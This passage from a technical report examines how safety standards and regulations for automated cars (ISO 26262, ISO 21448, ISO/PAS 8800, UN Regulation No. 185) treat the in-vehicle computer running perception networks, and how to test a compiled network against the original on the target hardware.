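A driver handover requires someone in the car who is awake, sober and able to understand the traffic within seconds, so a driverless robotaxi can't use it. A car at 30 m/s travels 300 m during a ten-second handover, and the system has to drive it safely over that distance. Handover therefore works much better for a gradual problem, such as rising chip temperature, than for a sudden loss of perception.

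The last two rows are ways to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the car can wait for help. The risk is minimal only compared with the alternatives. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, but if its rear cameras have failed, changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder could be worse.

When the main computer fails completely, a small backup controller can still stop the car if it has a path to follow. The main computer can send it a new stopping path with every frame, so the latest one is only a fraction of a second old when the failure occurs. But braking gently at 3 m/s² from 30 m/s takes ten seconds and 150 m, and the path can't account for a person who steps onto the road during that time. To brake harder for that person, the backup needs a working sensor of its own, such as a forward radar, with a power supply that the original fault hasn't disabled.

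## What the standards and regulations require

The computer in the car is subject to both standards and regulations. Standards, most of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describe how engineers should develop and test a system. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a carmaker that ignores them will find it harder to show after a crash that it took reasonable care. Regulations determine whether a carmaker may sell the car.

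ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. The United Nations, whose vehicle rules many countries apply, has drafted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems and has had Regulation No. 156 on software updates since 2021. Together, these documents touch on all five premises, but they mostly leave the carmaker to decide what counts as enough evidence:

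| Document | Same answers | In time | Heat and supply | Hardware faults | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Tests on the target computer, confidence in tools | Estimate of running time | Hardware stress tests | Numerical targets | Change management |
| ISO 21448 | Only as a limit of the function | Only as a limit of the function | Only as a limit of the function | Not covered | Monitoring in the field |
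| ISO/PAS 8800 | Comparison of development and target environments | Requirements set by the carmaker | Through ISO 26262 | Through ISO 26262 | Repeated review of the assurance argument |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (draft) | Carmaker's safety case | Carmaker's safety case | Carmaker's safety case | Description of the response to failures | Monitoring after sale |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Control of software updates |

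### How a hazard gets its ASIL

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and ISO is preparing a third. Work under the standard starts with a hazard analysis of the whole car. Engineers list the ways a function could go wrong, pair each one with driving situations, and rate every combination on three scales. The top ratings are S3 for severity (injuries that are likely to be fatal), E4 for exposure (situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time), and C3 for controllability (fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm).

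Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied this method to camera perception in cars at Level 3 and above. One of their hazards is a perception output that arrives too late for the car to brake or steer. They rated it C3 because no driver could take over in time. For C3 hazards, ISO 26262 assigns these levels:

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
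|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | A | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management, which means that the carmaker's normal development process is enough and ISO 26262 adds nothing to it.

For example, a late detection on a motorway can kill people, so its severity is S3, and many cars spend over a tenth of their time on motorways, so the exposure is E4. With a controllability rating of C3, the hazard gets ASIL D. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, controllability would be C2 and the level would fall to ASIL C. With E4 and C3, a failure that causes only light injuries gets ASIL B. The same network on the same chip can therefore need very different amounts of protection, depending on which function uses it.

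Engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard and assign it the hazard's ASIL. Pavlitska and colleagues' goal is that perception information arrives "within safety-critical deadlines". The ASIL determines how rigorous the engineering has to be, but it doesn't specify the deadlines in milliseconds. The carmaker has to calculate those from speeds, braking and detection distances, as in the earlier lorry example.

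The ratings also depend on who makes them. Pavlitska and colleagues relied on their own judgement, without accident data or a panel of experts, and they name this as the main limitation of their analysis. They also assessed the problem as a security risk, with an attacker causing the delay. They rated slowing perception with flickering lights as a medium risk. They rated a delay between perception and planning as a low risk, which they would accept and monitor, because an attacker could hardly exploit it. A team that did only the security analysis could easily neglect a delay that Pavlitska and colleagues rated as beyond any driver's control in their safety analysis.

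*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a driver-supervised assistance system in which AI components rated QM can still create safety risks. A low rating may assume that the driver is watching the road. If drivers come to trust the system and look away, they are less able to control the hazard than the analysis assumed, but the carmaker has protected the network against bit flips only as far as the original rating required.

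### Hardware, software and tools in ISO 26262

Part 5 of the standard contains the failure-rate targets described earlier, along with tests of the hardware under heat and electrical stress. Part 11 explains how to apply the standard to chips. It covers how to estimate a chip's failure rate, including soft errors, and how to look for single faults that disable two supposedly independent parts of a chip. A chipmaker rarely knows which cars will use its product, so the standard lets it work from assumptions, such as how the chip will be cooled or which wrong outputs are dangerous. The carmaker must then check that these assumptions are true of its car.

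Engineers can also divide an ASIL D goal between two independent channels that each meet ASIL B. Carmakers can therefore use a chip like Orin, which NVIDIA rates at ASIL B overall, in a function that needs ASIL D. But the two channels together must still meet the original goal's failure-rate target.

Part 6, on software, is directly relevant to the first two premises. If engineers test software anywhere other than on the target computer, they have to analyse the differences and plan additional tests on the target. If they generate code from a model, the standard highly recommends a back-to-back test between model and code at ASIL C and D. They also have to estimate the running time and memory the software will need.

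These rules suit conventional control software better than they suit neural networks. In a brake controller, engineers can trace each block of code to a requirement and check whether their tests have exercised every branch. A network has millions of weights, and engineers can't trace the value of any one of them to a requirement. Running one image through the network can execute almost every line of its code, so full code coverage is easy to achieve and provides almost no evidence about whether the network detects cyclists. The rule on back-to-back tests is easier to apply to networks, but the standard doesn't specify how closely the outputs have to match.

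Part 8 deals with development tools, such as the compiler that produces the inference engine. Engineers judge whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the product, and how likely they are to notice it. If later tests would almost certainly reveal the error, they can use the tool as it is. If not, they need evidence that the tool is reliable.

For neural-network compilers, this judgement depends mostly on the quality of the back-to-back test. An accuracy test would reveal a large error but could miss one that affects only the detection of riders at dusk, so a carmaker can't use average accuracy to show that it would notice the compiler's mistakes.

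### ISO 21448 and the limits of the function

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, including those from foreseeable misuse. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency under the standard. The specification may be incomplete, for example because nobody considered pedestrians carrying mattresses, or the system may be unable to do what the specification requires. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger a hazard, reduce the risk from known ones, and test for unknown ones. An annex to the standard discusses machine learning.

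The in-vehicle computer is a minor topic in ISO 21448, but it can cause a performance insufficiency. If a carmaker compresses a detector to fit a cheaper chip, the detector's range might fall from 80 to 60 metres even though every component is working correctly. Whether this counts as a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448 or a design fault under ISO 26262 depends on what the engineers specified and when they noticed the loss.

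### ISO/PAS 8800 and AI in the car

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and already lists it for revision. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Its scope includes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, which match the three ways to miss a pedestrian described earlier.

ISO/PAS 8800 relies mostly on older standards. According to ISO, it adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. Clause 6 explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and classifies root causes. One annex lists the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another discusses what could count as a "software unit" in a neural network.

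Clause 12 covers testing the AI component by itself and then integrating it into the larger system, and it compares virtual with physical testing. Clause 14 covers operation, including field data, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and retraining, reapproval and redeployment. Clause 15 extends the idea of tool confidence to AI development frameworks, the software engineers use to build and train networks.

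The requirement most relevant to whether test results will hold on the road concerns the change of computer. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises it as follows: engineers have to identify the differences between the development environment and the target execution environment, evaluate how these could affect the safety requirements, and change the design or the development process if necessary. A team could meet this requirement while accepting a 2% loss of accuracy, but only if it had compared its data-centre GPU with the car's chip and justified the decision.

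ISO leaves this open on purpose. The introduction explains that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptable risk because AI has too many applications and changes too quickly. The document focuses on helping each project build its own assurance argument and leaves hazard analysis to other standards. It also doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, so a team is unlikely to find guidance on how many calibration images to use.

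### The stop-sign example

Hawkins's paper for the British Standards Institution (BSI) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that detects traffic signs. It shows where the numbers in an assurance argument come from.

The example starts with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this, engineers derive the acceptable probability of missing a single sign, given that the camera sees each sign in many frames. The detector must therefore correctly find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which they are within 80 metres. The error in a sign's position must not exceed 1.2 metres. Hawkins then translates these requirements into one that can be tested on labelled images, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes.

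Each step depends on assumptions about braking, speed and the planner. The developer makes these assumptions, and ISO/PAS 8800 supplies none of the figures.

The engineers in the example train a YOLO detector on about 52,000 images from German roads and remove signs that don't exist in Britain. People outside the development team assemble the verification images, and the team adds artificial haze to find out when the detector fails. The chosen model's precision stays above 0.90 up to half the maximum haze.

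None of this depends on the computer in the car. Hawkins assumes that the carmaker addresses random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform elsewhere, and notes that the example doesn't cover every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800. Because the training images came from a different camera than the target vehicle's, the example includes a check that the two cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution, but it includes no similar check of the computer.

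The check would matter because a detector can fail the 95% requirement when the chip slows down, even though its precision on the test images hasn't changed. Suppose the car approaches a stop sign at 20 m/s with a camera that takes ten frames a second. The sign is within 80 metres for four seconds, or 40 frames, and the detector has to find it in at least 38. If the chip is hot and needs 129 ms per frame, as in the earlier example, it processes only about 31 of the 40, so even a perfect detector would fail.

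A developer could object that the requirement should count only the frames the network processes, in which case the hot chip passes, or that 31 detections are plenty because the car needs only about 25 metres for a hard stop. Both objections may be right, but somebody has to decide whether to accept them, and the people who tested the detector on images had no reason to consider that question.

### What falls between the two teams

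There are good reasons to separate the network from its platform. Hardware engineers have well-tested methods for dealing with bit flips and failed power supplies, and most of these methods work for any software. People who train networks know about data and labels, but few could estimate the failure rate of a memory chip. Testing every hardware fault with every scene would also take too long. So the network team assumes that the platform runs the model correctly, and the platform team commits to ensuring that it does. This lets a chipmaker sell one chip to many carmakers without analysing each of their networks.

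Dividing the work between a platform team and a network team is effective as long as both mean the same thing by running the network "correctly". If engineers calibrate a network for integer arithmetic using only bright daytime images, the car can miss a pedestrian at dusk even though both teams did their work properly. The platform team finds that the chip computed every integer exactly as instructed, and the network team finds no insufficiency because it tested the 32-bit version, which detects the pedestrian.

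Late detections can go unnoticed in a similar way. A lidar detector that slows down in crowded scenes has no hardware fault, and its outputs are correct when tested on recorded frames. The platform team can measure its running time, but only the network team is likely to know which scenes slow it down.

The platform team needs information about the network even to analyze hardware faults. The failure-rate calculation depends heavily on the share of bit flips that are dangerous, which in turn depends on the network's weights, the number format and the traffic around the car. Retraining the network could change that share, but the team may see no reason to repeat its analysis if the chip and memory are the same.

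The comparison of environments in ISO/PAS 8800 could close these gaps if one person is responsible for it and can see both teams' results. If each team fills in its own half, the comparison will probably repeat the same assumptions.

### Guidance on the execution platform in other documents

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives advice on AI in safety functions for all industries. It sorts AI technologies by how well existing safety standards cover them. For the simplest class, ISO 26262 is enough. The report also covers redundant architectures and using conventional safety functions to supervise equipment that AI controls, much like the simplex design. Simkin's slides describe a plan to continue the report as a technical specification, and the successor project is ISO/IEC TS 22440.

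UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety case of an autonomous product. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it explicitly addresses non-determinism. That would include software whose outputs differ from one run or build to the next. They compared nine standards, reports and laws, and marked only UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 as covering the difficulty of running large networks on limited hardware, which they call efficiency. The comparison doesn't show how thoroughly either document covers it.

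ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and validation of whole automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within its permitted area and conditions. The standard addresses AI in an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800, so it leaves the same questions about the platform open.

### The law in December 2026

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted on 24 June 2026, with national laws to follow |
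| UN | Regulation No. 185 | Objection period runs until 30 January 2027 |
| UN | Regulation No. 156 | In force since 2021 |
| EU | Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, current version from 24 March 2026 |
| US | Recall law | In force |
| US | Guidance on automated driving | Voluntary, under revision |
| China | Mandatory standard on automated driving | Drafted and awaiting approval in June 2026 |

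#### The new UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and recognises approvals from the other countries. Technical regulation No. 26 belongs to an agreement that includes the United States and China, and it takes effect only through each country's laws.

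Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on July 30, 2026, and they have six months to object. It becomes law on adoption unless more than a fifth of them object. This timeline fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

Both texts apply to Level 3 and above. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case, which serves the same purpose as an assurance argument, and the rules prescribe no fixed set of tests. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), likewise finds that no single performance figure decides whether a system passes. The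 US road safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the draft's other main elements: a safety management system at the manufacturer, requirements for its test environment, and monitoring of cars on the road.

This framework covers the in-car computer mainly through the evidence that an assessor demands. A proposal of June 10, 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. If the simulations ran the perception network on data-centre GPUs, the documented limitations should include the differences in arithmetic and timing from the in-car computer. The proposal would also require manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, for example through redundancy or by withdrawing automated driving.

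It is hard to predict how strictly authorities will apply these provisions, because the guidance on interpreting them was still under revision in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Britain has also pointed out, in a paper catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them.

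Another British paper from October considers whether a supplier could get approval for an automated driving system separately from the car, as it can for lamps or tyres. Authorities would then not have to reassess the same system in every car model. But the computer's speed depends on the cooling system, which is part of the car. The paper suggests keeping some validation in the vehicle, and for the computer this would have to include a heat test.

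Driver-assistance systems have a separate UN regulation because the driver remains responsible throughout. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex includes principles for judging whether virtual tests are credible.

#### Software updates

UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to have an audited process for software updates. Before releasing an update, a carmaker has to check that it is compatible with the last known hardware and software of the target cars, and check whether it affects any system that an authority has approved. If it does, the approval may need to be extended before the release. The compatibility check guards against sending a network compiled for one chip to a car that has a different chip. The regulation doesn't specify how a carmaker should find out whether a recompiled network detects the same pedestrians as the original.

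Regulation No. 185 doesn't settle the matter either. In May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for later work. In October, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a manufacturer manages its AI, including data, validation and control of changes, so that they wouldn't have to repeat the approval for each new model. This would suit companies that retrain often, and an authority could hardly examine every release in depth. But the audit would protect riders at dusk only if the manufacturer's process includes a test that would show when a model fails to detect them, and a limit on such failures beyond which the model isn't released.

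#### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Its original text gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target that a manufacturer could use. The target covers the whole system, so the manufacturer has to work out how much of that risk the perception computer may contribute.

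The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including accuracy and robustness, but these don't apply directly to cars. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. If the EU ever limits how much a deployed network in a car may differ from the tested one, it will therefore probably do so through type approval.

#### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no authority approves them before sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars free of charge, whether or not it followed ISO 26262.

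The two Tesla recalls described earlier show that this system handles obvious hardware failures well. An overheating chip or a shorted board produces blank screens, warranty claims and replaced parts, which the manufacturer can count. A compiled network that misses slightly more cyclists than the original produces no such evidence. Drivers using an assistance system would brake for the cyclist and rarely report the miss, and after a crash investigators would need both versions of the network to find the cause.

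NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 31, 2027. The possible chapters include safety cases, verification and monitoring after deployment, but none of the proposed titles mentions the vehicle's computer.

#### China

China helped to draft the global technical regulation and is preparing its own mandatory standard. The standard will contain more detailed technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft was complete by June 2026 and going through approval. It includes standardised test scenarios, which would give authorities a more uniform basis for comparison than safety cases alone. Details such as the car's temperature during the test will determine whether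 these scenarios reveal problems with the computer. A separate mandatory standard on software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

### Should there be a numerical limit?

None of these standards and regulations appears to set a numerical limit on how much a deployed model may differ from the tested one. Their numbers concern other things, such as the rate of dangerous hardware failures. The 95% and 0.90 in Hawkins's example are a developer's choices, and the 99% in MLPerf Automotive is a condition for entering a benchmark.

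The main argument for leaving the limit to manufacturers is that the same difference between the original and deployed models can be harmless in one car and dangerous in another. A rule that allowed the deployed model to miss at most 0.1% more objects than the original would count missing a distant parked car the same as missing a nearby child. How much a miss matters also depends on whether a lidar would detect the same object and how the planner reacts.

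A single limit would also be hard to define. A limit on average accuracy would pass a deployed model that misses different objects from the original, as long as it doesn't miss more. A limit on disagreements between the two models would catch this, but it would also reject a deployed model that found every object the original did and 200 more. Since compression methods change every year, a limit that is reasonable now could soon be too lax or rule out better designs.

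However, manufacturers have an interest in choosing a limit their product already meets. The designers of MLPerf Automotive were not selling a car, yet they chose 99% largely because existing compressed networks could reach it. A carmaker that has already bought its chips has a much stronger reason to do the same. Without a common figure, an assessor can check whether the carmaker's argument is consistent but has little basis for calling the limit too generous. Two authorities could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and buyers would not be told of either conclusion.

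ISO 26262 applies one failure-rate target, 10 FIT (10 failures per billion hours), to very different designs, but the target counts only failures that defeat a safety goal. Engineers therefore work out the consequences of failures before they compare their result with the target. A limit on differences in a network's output would apply before anyone had done that analysis, so the standard gives critics of the present approach less support than it appears to.

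A universal percentage therefore seems a poor idea, but that doesn't justify leaving everything to carmakers. Regulators could require them to declare their limits before testing, with separate limits for different distances and for pedestrians, cyclists and other classes. Carmakers would also have to measure the differences on the target computer and give the authority the results, including the cases in which only the original network found the object. The safety case in the UN rules can already accommodate such evidence, and the planned work on updates and thresholds would be an obvious place to require it.

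## Testing on the target computer and after a change

A carmaker has to run the deployed model on the target computer to find out how it differs from the network its engineers tested. The fifth premise is that the results still hold after the software or the computer changes. A team has to check this again after each change by working out which results the change could have affected and repeating those tests.

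NVIDIA's safety report describes a common workflow in which engineers train a network on one kind of data-centre computer, validate it in simulation on another, and then install it in the car. Testing that stopped at the simulation would leave all five premises unverified.

### Four kinds of test

In a data-centre test, the trained network processes recorded or simulated scenes on a server. Hundreds of servers can share the work, so this is the easiest way to cover many scenes. But the test doesn't use the car's computer, so it can't confirm that the results will hold in the car.

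In a processor-in-the-loop test, the compiled network runs on the target chip, often on a development board, while an ordinary computer sends it images and collects the outputs. The test checks whether these outputs match those of the original network. It also measures the network's running time, but without the other software that would compete for the chip in the vehicle.

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the complete production computer, including its software, to a simulator that imitates the sensors and the rest of the car. If the computer brakes, the simulated car slows down and the next images show its new position. A weakness of this test is that a network may react differently to computer graphics than to camera images. Recorded camera images avoid this problem, but they don't change when the computer brakes.

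A vehicle test adds the real sensors, wiring and cooling. It can reveal conditions that nobody thought to simulate, such as the combined heat of computing and fast charging that led to Tesla's 2022 recall. But a test fleet encounters few rare events, and engineers can't exactly repeat an event such as a pedestrian stepping out.

| Test | Same answers | In time | Heat and supply | Hardware faults |
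|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | No | No | No | Effect on the trained network only |
| Processor-in-the-loop | Yes | Network alone | No | Effect on the deployed model |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Yes, for the images supplied | Yes, with all software running | Yes, in a climate chamber | Detection and fallback |
| Vehicle | Too few cases | Yes, in the conditions met | Checks the real cooling system | Only a few planned faults |

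Repeating a test after a change provides evidence for the fifth premise, so it helps if the test is easy to repeat. Gräfe and colleagues' fault-injection tool saves the location and bit position of every fault, so a team can inject the same faults into a retrained network. This works only if the network keeps its structure and number format. For example, bit 30 of a 32-bit weight has no counterpart in an 8-bit weight. The tool runs in PyTorch, a training framework, so it tests the trained network, not the inference engine.

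### A back-to-back test, step by step

1. Fix the exact build. The team records a digital fingerprint of the engine file, the versions of the compiler, runtime library, driver and ONNX format, the calibration images, the board revision and the power mode. The cars must later get this same engine file.
2. Set the limits. ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for each test case of an AI component, according to Hawkins. The team should write them down before it sees any results. One limit could be that the deployed model never misses, for more than half a second, a pedestrian within braking distance whom the original network detects.
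3. Replay recorded drives on both platforms. Both versions receive identical pixels and process every frame, however long that takes, so this step tests only the answers. The team then repeats the replay with the car's own image processing in front of the deployed model. Any new disagreements come from that processing.
4. Compare object by object. Software pairs each box with the overlapping box of the same class in the other output and lists those without a partner. It joins consecutive frames into one event, since a cyclist who is missing for 30 frames is one problem.
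5. Weight the differences by consequence. The team runs the planner on both object lists. Suppose the drives produce 5,000 disagreements and 4,980 of them leave the car's path and speed unchanged. Engineers can then review the other 20 on video.
6. Repeat the replay in a climate chamber. The production computer runs its full software load at the car's limits of temperature and supply voltage. The images now arrive at the camera's normal rate, so a skipped frame counts as a miss. The team logs chip temperature, clock speed and latency for every frame.

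The logs help to explain late outputs. If latency rises as the clock speed falls, the chip is probably throttling, but if latency rises while the clock speed is steady, competing software is a more likely cause. Heat should not change the outputs. If the same engine gives different outputs for the same frame when the chip is hot, the team should first rule out software whose results vary from run to run and then suspect a hardware fault.

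### How much difference to allow

Aviation starts from a stricter rule than the car industry. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that conventional certification requires tests on the target computer unless the manufacturer can justify relying on tests done elsewhere. The paper, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, describes how to justify this without requiring bit-identical outputs.

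Their method treats the permitted error as a budget. The trained network uses up part of it, and the conversion may use the rest. One of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error could be at most 0.07, on the network's own output scale, and the trained network's was 0.053, which left 0.017. They repeated this for eight accuracy measures and took the smallest remainder, 0.008, as the most that any output could change. They then compared the outputs on 4,288 test inputs:

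| Version of the weight estimator | Largest change in output | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded chip | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03 | No |

An 8-bit version would almost certainly have failed too, although a detector in a car may have a larger budget. The result for the embedded chip is a best case, because the team switched off all compiler optimisation there. Perception networks in cars need that optimisation to finish on time.

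The comparison requires only the outputs of the two versions, not correct labels. A carmaker can therefore run it on thousands of hours of unlabelled driving recordings and have people examine only the cases where the outputs differ.

For detectors, Valot and colleagues calculate how far the corners of a box can move before its overlap with the true box becomes too small. Suppose a distant pedestrian is 8 pixels wide and 20 tall, and the trained network draws a box of 7 by 18 pixels inside the true one. The overlap is 79%. If the conversion makes the box 2 pixels narrower and 2 pixels shorter, the overlap falls to 50%, the usual limit for a correct detection. For a nearby pedestrian of 40 by 100 pixels with a box of 36 by 90, the same change only lowers the overlap from 81% to 75%. Using the same tolerance in pixels for the whole image would therefore be too loose for distant objects or needlessly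 strict for near ones.

A new input could produce a larger change than any seen in the 4,288 inputs tested. Valot and colleagues suggest stating a maximum probability that a new input exceeds the limit. A team needs enough independent cases to support that figure.

### How many cases are enough

The 3/n rule for missed deadlines applies to harmful disagreements too. If each case has a probability p of one, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

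(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that fewer than 1 case in 100,000 is harmful, a team needs about 300,000 cases with no harmful disagreements. If it finds one, the bound for n cases rises to about 4.7/n, so it needs about 474,000 cases in total.

At ten frames a second, a car records 300,000 frames in a little over eight hours. But consecutive frames are not independent. If a pedestrian stays in view for four seconds, the car records 40 nearly identical images, and a model that misses the pedestrian in one will probably miss them in the next. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with this formula:

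effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per pedestrian, and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent frames to 1 for frames that always give the same result. With 300,000 frames and 40 per pedestrian, the effect is large:

| Correlation ρ | Effective cases | Upper bound on harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 14,600 | 1 in 4,900 |
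| 0.9 | 8,300 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1 | 7,500 | 1 in 2,500 |

A team that has seen no harmful disagreements can't measure how strongly they correlate across frames of the same pedestrian. The cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count pedestrians instead of frames. If the recordings contain 30 pedestrians an hour, reaching 300,000 takes 10,000 hours of driving. Replaying that in real time would take almost 14 months on one target computer, or three weeks on 20.

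Even different pedestrians may not be independent cases. Everyone filmed on one rainy evening is seen in the same light and through the same wet lens, so a weakness at dusk can affect them all. Ten thousand hours from many cities and seasons are therefore much stronger evidence than ten thousand hours from one test route. Rare classes also need their own count. If 1% of the 300,000 cases are cyclists, the bound for cyclists is only 1 in 1,000.

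Boards vary, so a replay on one is weak evidence of how another with a slower chip or a poorly fitted heat sink will perform. The heat and timing tests should therefore include several boards, preferably some at the edge of the manufacturing tolerances.

A limit of 1 harmful disagreement per 100,000 pedestrians is a weak guarantee for a large fleet. If a million cars each pass 30 pedestrians a day, it allows up to 300 harmful disagreements daily. A replay of practical size can't rule out rarer errors, so the assurance argument also needs evidence about how the compiler works.

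### Confidence in the compiler

Under ISO 26262, engineers assign a development tool a confidence level from 1 to 3. A level 1 compiler needs no further evidence, but engineers must qualify a level 3 compiler before using it, for example by testing it systematically or by showing a record of successful use.

Valot and colleagues similarly argue that unless a tool for exporting or converting networks is qualified or has enough experience in service, somebody has to review the original and converted models to establish that they are equivalent. Nobody can do this review by hand, because the models have millions of weights.

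The inference engine and the runtime library go into the car, so the carmaker has to verify them as it would other safety-related software. Qualifying the compiler doesn't show that the engineers chose suitable calibration images, and a certified runtime will run a badly quantised network without correcting its errors.

### What a certificate covers

Certificates let a carmaker reuse a supplier's safety work, but each has a limited scope:

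| Certified item | What the certificate supports | What the carmaker still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Failure rates and safety mechanisms, under stated assumptions | That cooling, supply and use match the assumptions |
| Operating system | Scheduling, memory separation and error handling | That its own programs meet their deadlines |
| Inference runtime | Correct loading and execution of an engine | That the engine detects what the trained network detects |
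| Development process | That the supplier works in a controlled way | That the particular product is safe |

Each certificate also applies to a particular software version. *Safe Travels*, which Burke wrote for NVIDIA, reports that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, first certified version 5.2 of DriveOS, NVIDIA's car operating system, to ASIL B. TÜV SÜD later certified DriveOS 6.0 and NVIDIA's automotive development process to ASIL D, according to the product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety programme. DriveOS includes TensorRT, but a carmaker has to check the certificate and safety manual to see which parts of TensorRT it may use in the car.

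The newer Thor developer kit runs DriveOS 7. NVIDIA's *Take It for a Spin* says that Thor meets ISO 26262, but the certificate for DriveOS 6.0 doesn't carry over to version 7. AEE Mobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* calls Halos OS, the software platform for robotaxis, safety-certified. However, it describes the platform's operating system as "designed to meet" ASIL D, which is a design goal rather than a certification.

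NVIDIA also runs an inspection lab for companies that build on its platform. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, with a scope that includes ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the inspectors review hardware and software designs and their documentation against NVIDIA's safety manuals and the standards. A product that passes is "Halos Certified" for the requirements inspected, and certification by an outside agency is a separate step.

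When NVIDIA launched the lab, it expected to add testing later, but the lab's current description covers only reviews of designs and documents. The label is therefore no evidence that a carmaker's compiled network detects the same pedestrians as the original network. NVIDIA's inspectors are especially familiar with how customers should use its chips, and a review could well catch a wrong power setting or an uncertified runtime. But NVIDIA earns money when those customers' products reach the market, which is a good reason to keep the outside certification.

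### A fixed meaning for ONNX files

A back-to-back test can show that two versions disagree, but sometimes nobody can say which is right. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematically exact definition of what a file computes. For example, Valot and colleagues note that ONNX doesn't define what happens when a result exceeds the range of its number format. The largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so one tool might keep 127 + 1 at 127 while another wraps it around to −128, and each developer could claim to follow ONNX.

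As early as 2019, Cai, Zhou and colleagues found in *Sionnx* that ONNX's own tests were too limited to verify that an implementation follows the standard, and they wrote software to generate more.

Since 2024, a working group called SONNX has been writing a safety-related profile of ONNX, which is a restricted version with exact definitions. As of May 2026, it had not announced a release date. In the conference talk *SONNX*, Jenn describes the aim as meeting the needs of safety-critical industries without departing from the main standard. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists members including Airbus, Thales and several research institutes, but no carmaker.

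The public code for *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes each operation in words, formulas and examples, then defines it in a form that proof software can check. The programmers extract C code from a version they have proved to match the definition. Engineers could use such code as a reference when testing a faster implementation. So far, the public code covers only a subset of operations, and its example network is a logistic regression, which is much smaller than BEVFormer.

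The finished profile would settle disputes like the one over 127 + 1. Making two chips round the same way would also require fixing the order of every addition and the way each chip executes it. Carmakers would still need back-to-back tests, but they could more easily tell a compiler error from a permitted difference.

### Which evidence survives a change

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Tests to repeat |
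|---|---|---|
| New weights, same structure | Hardware failure rates, cooling data, confidence in the compiler | Accuracy, calibration, back-to-back test, fault injection, latency |
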